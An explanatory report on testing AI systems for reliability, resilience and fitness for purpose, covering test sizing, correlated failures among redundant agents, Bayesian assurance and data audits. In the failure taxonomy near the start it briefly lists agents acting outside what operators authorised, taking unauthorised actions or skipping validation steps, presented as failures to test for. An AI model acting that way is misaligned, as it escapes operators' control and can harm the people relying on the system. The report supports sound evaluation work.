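# Testing whole AI systems for reliability, resilience and fitness for purpose in high-risk settings

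## What is being tested: the whole system and its purpose

Testing an AI system means gathering evidence about whether it does its job well enough for the people who depend on it, where they use it. US government agencies call this test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Much published testing covers only the AI model, the trained program that turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Hospitals, airlines and armed forces deploy the model as part of an AI system, which also includes its data feeds, software, tools, safeguards, operators and procedures.

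Model scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. A high score is a reasonable place to start, but a model can still fail once a developer builds it into a system with an organisation's own data, document search, safeguards and long conversations, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out. The same weakness also causes different harm in different systems. A model that invents facts may get a historical date wrong in general conversation. In a customer-service system it may invent a refund policy, and if the system can issue payments it may send the wrong refund.

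### The model and the system around it

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes an assistant for maintenance technicians that goes wrong although no single part appears to have failed. The assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has superseded, and nothing in the system checks whether the retrieved procedure is still in force. The language model presents the old procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. Each part could easily have passed a separate test, because the search found a document that matched the question, the model reported its contents accurately, and the technician followed written instructions.

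Multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts, a common engineering calculation, does not account for this kind of failure. If three parts each work 99 times in 100 and fail independently, the chain works about 97 times in 100, because 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97. For systems made of several AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions), Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying in this way without evidence of independence, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. With the maintenance assistant, the problem arises before the multiplication, because each part passes by its own measure and the failure isn't counted in any part's reliability.

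Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels:

- a technical component fails, for instance through a wrong prediction or a broken data format;
- the operational loop fails, as when an agent skips a validation step or relies on stale information;
- an agent's conduct goes outside what its operators authorised;
- a network of agents, or the governance around it, lets errors spread.

The maintenance assistant fits the second level best, though one incident can span several levels. One auditing practitioner, quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), called failures "rarely isolated to the model", and a larger set of records supports that view. Researchers at Macquarie University analysed 266 safety events involving AI medical devices, reported to the US medical regulator over six years, and found problems at every stage of use. Problems with how people used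 the devices, and for what, were more likely to lead to harm, according to the university's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*.

Testing each part alone and then testing the parts together is the traditional method, and it remains good practice. A US defence toolkit, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for both. But the method works less well for AI than for ordinary software, and NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, gives several reasons. Large models do not divide into units that an evaluator can check one by one, and their unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to work out how they will affect the software built on them. Developers also seldom see how end users work, and end users lack the developers' technical insight.

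There is some disagreement about where the system ends. A recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, treats models as components that become systems once a developer adds something more, such as a user interface. The boundary matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, such laws are intended to give model providers and system providers different obligations. For testing, a wider boundary that includes operators and procedures is more useful, because the superseded procedure did no harm until a technician acted on it.

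### Four properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. If $T$ is the time of the first failure and $E$ stands for the conditions, then

$$R(t) = P(T > t \mid E).$$

For a system that works on request, reliability can be measured over a number of demands instead of a period of time. A demand is one occasion when someone or something calls on the system to do its job. An average accuracy score is not tied to a period, and often not to stated conditions, so it cannot replace $R(t)$.

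Model robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs are altered or unusual. A robust model can still sit inside an unreliable system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. When the researchers changed data formats and the names used in tool interfaces, most agents kept close to their normal success rate. When the researchers ran the same task five times with nothing changed, agents that could solve it often failed on some of the runs. (Rewording the instructions did hurt many of the models, so "robust" holds here only for the alterations that left performance intact.)

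Resilience is the ability to detect a failure or disruption, limit its effects and restore the service. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that a service can work well from day to day and still have too little resilience. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. A car at a dark signal sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. These checks had worked in smaller outages, but this time a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a response, and Waymo paused the service.

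Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the local fleet at about 1,000 cars and stressed a different cause, the loss of contact with remote staff when the outage also knocked out cellular networks. In both accounts, the weak point was the link between the cars and the people supporting them, which a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats every car as independent.

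Fitness for purpose is whether a system is good enough for a specific task, group of users and setting, given the consequences of its errors. A device can be accurate and still not be fit for purpose. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. Over 12 months, practices with the stethoscopes recorded new heart failure diagnoses at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which is no detectable difference. Clinicians used the device for 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two examinations per hundred patients.

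Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the stethoscope added steps to the appointment and fitted poorly with electronic records. Doctors found nearly twice as many new heart failure cases among the patients they examined with it, but they chose whom to examine, so part of that difference may be because those patients already seemed ill. As introduced, the device did not serve the purpose of raising detection across a whole practice.

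The same system can also be fit for one use and unfit for another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable if it acts without that review.

Authors disagree on how these terms relate, and some treat robustness as part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues make it one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. ISO/IEC (2023), an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, cites a companion standard that also lists robustness under reliability. *The UK's AI Principles*, guidance for British defence, separates the two, defining reliability as meeting defined requirements and robustness as coping with situations outside the intended design. *The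 Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) places both robustness and resilience under reliability, but holds that "performs correctly" and "fails safely" need different audits with different methods.

Combining several properties into one score can hide a weakness in one of them. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. An agent with 0.3 for consistency, 0.8 for predictability and 1.0 for robustness would score 0.7 overall, and a reader who saw only the 0.7 would not know that the agent seldom repeats its results. Keeping the properties separate avoids this.

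### What a reliability claim needs

A figure such as "99% reliable" means little without a definition of failure, the conditions under which the figure holds (the operating envelope) and documented evidence. Pan and colleagues draw these three requirements as a triangle.

Failure needs a careful definition. For the maintenance assistant, it could mean a superseded procedure on the screen or only a wrong action by the technician. Superseded procedures will appear at least as often as wrong actions, and testers can count them without waiting for damage. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable processes as failures, such as an unauthorised action or a privacy breach, even if the final answer is correct. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That rule needs a limit, because an assistant that passed every question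 to a person would never fail but would be useless.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions, users and inputs for which the claim is meant to hold. In driving, engineers call it the operational design domain. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Such a system should detect when it has left those conditions and refuse to operate. If it relies on machine learning to detect fog, it will sometimes be wrong, so testing must also cover how well it detects the boundary of the envelope.

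The operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use, can also change while the stated envelope stays the same. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then moved to one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or rural residents. Learning methods tend to do best on common cases, so errors rise when formerly rare cases become common. A reliability figure from the first hospital may therefore not hold at the second.

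Evidence has to match the other two parts. Pan and colleagues show this with tests of self-driving cars by four companies on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define failure as a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, and use state-required reports and the miles driven as evidence. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58, at a rate of 0.593. Without the mileage, Waymo would wrongly rank as worse than Zoox. The definition of failure also limits the claim, because dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a takeover isn't counted.

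Such evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues want organisations to document any change to the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow, and to retest whatever it affects. Loading new manuals into the maintenance assistant would count as such a change, even though the model stays the same.

### Building to specification and meeting the need

Verification checks whether developers built the system to its specification. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need. The National Academies describe the difference as one between building the system correctly and building the right system.

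Suppose the specification for the maintenance assistant required it to find the document closest to the technician's question and summarise it without adding anything. The assistant could pass verification on every trial and still fail validation, because the technician needs the procedure now in force and the specification had no requirement about dates. Further testing against that specification would not reveal this omission.

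Verification and validation therefore require different knowledge. A supplier can verify a system against a client's written requirements, but NIST explains that validation depends on knowing the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will use the system. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), accordingly offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, rather than one fixed test for all.

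AI systems are hard to verify. Engineers can prove mathematically that some conventional software has a required property, but such proofs do not scale to large neural networks. Nobody has a precise way to specify some of the properties either, such as what it means for an image to contain a car. The National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing, so its results will usually be probabilities.

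### What makes a setting high-risk

A setting is high-risk when a failure can kill, injure or cause serious loss. Laws such as the EU AI Act define the term in their own ways, but an evaluator decides how much evidence to demand based on the consequences of failure. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reserves the most urgent priority and most thorough risk management for systems that could cause serious injury or death.

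In medicine, a missed case of heart failure may be discovered only when the patient arrives at hospital as an emergency. Robotaxi failures can endanger people other than passengers. Axios warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. In aviation, the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In defence, the British guidance *Principles into Practice* lists loss of life, strategic disadvantage and breaches of international law among the possible results of failure.

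Pan and colleagues express risk roughly as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. The product is useful for comparisons, but it can hide the rare, severe harms that matter most in high-risk settings. A system that causes harm of size 1 once in 100 uses has the same score, 0.01, as one that causes harm of size 1,000 once in 100,000 uses. A short trial would reveal the first problem and very probably miss the second. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in safety as violating a separate, hard constraint.

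### The kinds of evidence

No single test covers the whole system and its purpose. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, using the maintenance assistant as an example.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Example for the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical theory | How much testing does a given reliability claim need? | How many correct answers would support a claim of one failure in 10,000? |
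| Data audit | Do the records and labels represent the task, and would a second collection agree with the first? | Does the document store show which procedures are in force? |
| Laboratory test of the complete system | Are results stable over repeated runs and under deliberate faults? | What reaches the technician when the search times out or returns an old version? |
| Simulation | How does the system behave in rare or dangerous situations? | What advice does it give during an emergency repair? |
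| Experiment with users | Do people make better decisions with the system than without it? | Do technicians notice a superseded procedure? |
| Trial at the place of use | Does the system improve results in everyday work? | Do repairs go better in a working depot? |
| Service and incident records | How, and how often, does the system fail after release? | How many wrong procedures appear per thousand queries? |

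## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose the supplier of the maintenance assistant wants to claim that it shows a superseded procedure less than once in 1,000 queries. Testers can calculate how many queries in a row it must answer without showing one to support that claim. The number grows quickly as the claim gets stronger, and for some life-critical systems it is too large for any feasible test.

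### The zero-failure rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant fails on one demand. If the demands are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, $n$ has to be large enough that a system with failure probability $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

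Supporting a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes exactly 2,995 tests with no failures. Dividing 3 by the claimed failure rate gives a close estimate of the number of tests needed. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by about 4.6.

| Claim: fails less than once in | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | 459 |
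| 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multiples for software that runs continuously, but they count hours of operation instead of demands. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure.

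A good system can still fail such a test. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 queries, ten times better than the claim requires, has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 without a failure. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but then they need about 4,740 queries. They can't switch to this plan after a failure in the zero-failure test, because that would give a bad system a second chance to pass.

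A failure-free run is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to expect. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites a 1993 result by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini that a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another $t_0$ without failure. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. The chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is then $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance is 91% for the next 100 hours and 50% for the next 1,000.

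### Claims too strong to test

Aircraft flight control needs far smaller failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system's probability of failure be at most $10^{-9}$ during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before failing, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than 10 copies, which makes the average wait about 114,000 years. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

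Reliability growth models can still require impractically long testing to support claims of very low failure rates. Developers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again. The model extrapolates the trend in the failure rate, so it can use evidence from every earlier version. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, and the fitted trend reached that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic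 because they assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In Littlewood's example of debugging a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

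Littlewood's more serious objection, which applies even to modest claims, is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, and the history from before the repair has no evidence of whether it did. His cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair.

Road deaths are far more common than the failures Butler and Finelli had in mind, but the same arithmetic applies. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, gives their inputs: a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. The zero-failure rule then gives

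$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. (Waymo's passenger service has since covered a distance of that order.) Measuring the death rate, as opposed to showing that it lies below a limit, takes much longer. An estimate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count, and at the human rate 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

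One reply is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Counting crashes is a good way to get early evidence, but it supports a claim about deaths only if driverless cars have the same proportion of fatal crashes as human drivers. A system that avoids minor bumps but sometimes misreads a motorway junction might not. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to relying on any single net rate, because the public also cares about negligent driving and about risk moving from one group of people to another.

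### What the rule assumes

The calculation is valid only to the extent that the test matches real use. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from a product's operating history and claim a safety level. They think this generally fails because the conditions the mathematics depends on do not hold.

The test demands must match the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match be exact, and they illustrate why with a hidden maintenance mode found in some critical software. A particular combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, where it stops performing its critical function. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in a new installation, years of failure-free operation elsewhere will not predict the resulting failures.

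A reliability claim can also become false when the mix of familiar queries changes, as with the mix of patients at the National Academies' two hospitals. Suppose the maintenance assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 routine queries and 1 in 100 emergency queries. If emergencies make up 1% of queries at one depot, it fails there about once in 5,000 queries. If they make up 10% at another, it fails about once in 900, so a claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 queries would hold only at the first depot.

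Testers seldom know the mix of demands exactly either. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include that uncertainty in the reliability estimate. If $m$ of $M$ logged demands are of one kind, they put its expected share between $m/(M+s)$ and $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ is a small number that sets the weight given to prior belief. With 3 emergencies in 100 logged queries and $s = 2$, the expected share lies between 2.9% and 4.9%, and logging more queries narrows the range.

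Testers must also be able to detect failures. If they notice only half of them, 2,995 queries with no observed failures support a claim of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. An AI system's failures can be hard to notice because wrong outputs are often fluent and plausible. A superseded procedure, for example, looks like any other, so a tester who doesn't check its date will record a success. Checking the answers may easily take longer than running the test. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 2,500 hours to mark the 29,956 queries behind a claim of 1 in 10,000.

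Test demands may not be independent when testers repeat the same tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models on reading a chemical's hazard statements from saved pages of the European Chemicals Agency's website. They used nine substances and ran each about ten times per model, which gave 267 usable runs. The weakest model's 30 failures all came from three substances, on which it failed every time. The middle model's seven failures all came from one substance. Repeating a substance therefore gave almost no information about how the models would do on a new one, and Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267.

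Even an assessor who only suspects that demands are dependent should draw weaker conclusions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a conservative analysis of this problem, finds that observing some failures can, oddly, allow confidence in an autonomous vehicle to grow towards certainty. One explanation is that an unbroken record of successes is consistent with each result merely repeating the one before, while a few failures among many successes are evidence against this.

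Finally, the system has to stay the same during the test and afterwards. Ladkin and Littlewood ask for software that is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and keeps no memory from one demand to the next. AI agents are often not deterministic. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the configurations tested across four tasks finished in some runs but not in others. The rule can still hold despite this random variation, because $p$ can cover chance in the system as well as in the choice of query. Memory is a harder problem, because an assistant that carries over notes from earlier queries may get steadily better or worse, and then there is no single $p$ to estimate.

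Outside changes that affect a system can go unnoticed. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed two of their models through names that were not tied to a dated version, so the provider could change the model behind the name. Changes in a system's surroundings can also affect how it works. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

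### Why the failure rates of redundant parts do not multiply

Engineers often protect a service by running several versions of a part and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, modest tests of each one would support a very strong claim about the whole. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million executions. The vote fails only when at least two versions fail together, so if failures are independent, its failure probability is about $3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$ per execution. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

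Testing can't easily establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent.

There is also good reason to expect joint failures even from teams that never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on one in ten of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and multiplying the rates for two versions gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, because both versions' failures are confined to the same 1% of inputs. Littlewood attributes this argument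 to earlier theoretical work, and adds that designers of different versions tend to make similar mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write the same missile-interception program, and found many more joint failures than independence predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They asked for 69 versions, using 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed a 200-case screening test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

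Voting still gave a worthwhile improvement. The average single version failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. If the versions had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Ron and colleagues also found 11,844 groups with no failures at all. Even for a group chosen in advance, a million inputs without a failure support only a claim of at most about 3 failures per million, and these inputs were drawn uniformly at random rather than from an operational profile.

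Agents that share a base model have even more in common than two programmers do. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much information such agents add when they all read the same evidence. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ agents are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten agents are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate diversity, and recommends measuring how the models' behaviour is related and checking that against actual failures.

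The part that combines the answers can fail as well. If $\theta_V$ is the probability that the voting step fails and $\Phi$ the probability that at least two agents do, Tunctürk and colleagues calculate the failure probability of the whole arrangement as

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Adding agents can shrink $\Phi$ but never brings the total below $\theta_V$. In the chemical-hazard test, the estimated failure probability of the three-model vote was between 3.6% and 6.2%, assuming that the models failed independently and the voting step failed once in 1,000 demands. That is better than the middle model alone (8.2% to 12.6%) but not clearly better than the best one (0.05% to 3.6%). A voting step that failed on 5% of demands would erase most of the advantage over the middle model. These estimates are uncertain because the test covered only nine substances. A firmer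 conclusion is that a team that already has one very good model may gain little by letting two weaker ones outvote it.

The same reasoning applies to layers of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a safety technique that fails mostly independently of the others is often a better research priority than one that fails less often but at the same time as they do.

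### Making claims within these limits

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up on proving the strongest ones by experiment. Under their argument, experimental proof is still possible for systems with modest targets, or for systems that rarely receive inputs in service and can be tested quickly on each one. By their figures, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only about 16 days of testing to show that it meets the $10^{-9}$ requirement.

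Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from British defence work that engineers should put a number on software reliability wherever they can, even a rough one. His example is a safety analysis in which an accident happens if a mechanical part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of 1 in 100 and C at 1 in 100,000. Analysts who can't measure the software commonly give it an absurdly low failure rate, and C then looks like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, A and B fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate of C, and the money should go there first. (The multiplication assumes that a program and a mechanical part fail independently, which is more plausible than for two programs.)

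Ashmore also shows that large tests can be quick. His team's automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.61 million tests needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million, at 99% confidence, in under eight minutes. It could also try every possible input to a small control program within a day. Free text and medical scans have far too many possible inputs for that, and few AI outputs can be marked automatically with the same certainty as the outputs in Ashmore's tests. A narrow part of an AI system, such as the rule that decides when to hand over to a person, may have few enough possible inputs to test them all.

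Assessors can also use what they already believe about a system before the test begins. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. But few assessors can justify a whole distribution, and when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape they choose. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some value. The method then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

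Take the claim that the maintenance assistant fails less than once in 1,000 queries, and call that limit $b$. Suppose that before testing, the assessors are 80% confident ($\theta = 0.8$) that it does ten times better, failing no more than once in 10,000 ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$). The least favourable prior places the whole 80% exactly at $\varepsilon$, and the other 20% just above $b$, where a bad system has its best chance of passing by luck. After $n$ clean queries, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

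$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The Bayesian calculation reaches 95% at 1,731 queries, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. The Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief that the claim is true, while the zero-failure 95% is the minimum chance that a system that breaks the limit would fail the test.

The saving depends on the prior. With 90% initial confidence, 830 queries are enough, but with 50% it takes 3,270, which is more than the rule without any prior requires. If the assessors are 80% confident only that the assistant meets the limit, not that it does better, no number of clean queries raises the guaranteed confidence above 80%. This is because, in the worst case, the good systems are exactly at the limit and the bad ones just beyond it, and no test can tell them apart. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore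 presents the method as a way to make road testing feasible when confidence is already relatively high.

That confidence has to come from evidence other than the test itself. People usually cite good development practice, but Littlewood found surprisingly little evidence linking particular practices to the reliability of the finished software. For the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, assessors combined evidence about the development process, extensive testing and automated analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that one in 1,000 was enough.

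Littlewood also proposes a way to combine testing with proof when a complex system has a simple backup. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to argue that it contains no faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has a fault, he multiplies the two to get one failure in a million demands. This assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is easier to believe than that two faulty programs fail independently. For the maintenance assistant, the backup could be a small program that blocks any procedure missing from a register of those in force. Even a faultless program would let the wrong procedure through if the register was out of date.

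Simulation offers yet another route, since testers can deliberately oversample rare, dangerous situations and correct for it afterwards.

### Sizing evaluations of long agent tasks

Agents now work on tasks that take hours, so a few thousand failure-free runs of such a task may not be feasible. Evaluators usually estimate an average success rate instead, and must decide how many tasks to include and how often to repeat each one. They can base that choice on variance components, which show how much of the spread in scores comes from each source.

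For one agent, the two main sources are differences between tasks, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$, and differences between runs of the same task, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$. With $k$ tasks and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{kr}.$$

Suppose a pilot study puts the task variance at 0.16 and the run variance at 0.08, and the budget allows 300 runs. Fifty tasks with six runs each give a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, while 300 tasks with one run each give 2.8. With only 50 tasks, even unlimited repetition would not bring the error below 5.7 points, because repeating runs does not reduce the error from task variance. Evaluators still need repeated runs to measure consistency.

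Statisticians call this kind of projection a decision study, which is part of generalizability theory. The pilot has to include repeated runs even if the main evaluation won't. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, evaluators need repeated runs to separate an agent's particular difficulty with a task from random variation between runs.

*SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, shows how the number of tasks affects the precision of a measured success rate. Its developers ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 finance tasks, and the model succeeded on 42.6%. They then repeatedly drew smaller random sets from those tasks. The middle 90% of results ranged from 36.0% to 48.0% with 50 tasks, and from 41.0% to 44.3% with 300. The second range is narrower partly because 300 tasks are most of the 500, so it probably understates the uncertainty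 about tasks outside the collection.

Comparing agents adds further sources of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) asks whether a ranking would survive a change of tasks, of benchmark or of scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. It measures this with a coefficient that sets the variance of real differences between systems, $\sigma_o^2$, against the variance that can reorder them, $\sigma_\delta^2$:

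$$\frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking never depended on the test conditions. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 0.004, and differences in how well each model suits the one scaffold used add 0.002. The coefficient could not rise above 0.67, however many tasks were used. Testing the models in four scaffolds would cut the 0.002 to 0.0005 and raise the maximum to 0.89. A buyer choosing between two agents may therefore learn more from testing them in a second scaffold than from adding another hundred tasks.

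## Checking whether training and test data are valid and reliable

Any calculation of how much to test assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A data audit checks those assumptions and also examines the model's training data.

Auditors check whether a dataset is valid and reliable. It is valid if its records and labels represent what the system should learn, or what the test should measure. It is reliable if collecting or labelling the data again, independently, would give the same result. Suppose a clerk marks each procedure in the maintenance assistant's library as current if the log shows that anyone has opened the file in the past year. A second clerk using the same log would produce the same marks, so the marks are reliable. But they are not valid, because technicians may keep opening a superseded procedure for years.

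A good test can reveal the harm that mistakes in training data do to a system, but mistakes in test data distort the test results. If both sets contain the same mistake, the model learns it and the test counts it as correct.

### Where the records came from

An audit starts with provenance, the record of who collected the data, when, where, how and from whom. Without this information, an auditor can't judge whether the records match the intended use, or even whether they describe real people.

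Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, traced what happened to two datasets of unknown origin. One was a table of stroke patient data and the other a table of diabetes patient data, both uploaded by users to Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing datasets. They checked both against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the work. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

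The records also looked odd, according to *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian summary of the study. The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 records, of which 6,939 are exact duplicates. Nearly 30,000 of the supposed patients have a body mass index between 27 and 28. The whole table contains only 18 combinations of blood glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over two to three months), although both vary widely in a real population. The stroke table has 5,110 records and no patient older than 82. Only 0.3% of its values are missing, almost all for body mass index, whereas real medical records usually have gaps because doctors don't order every test for every patient.

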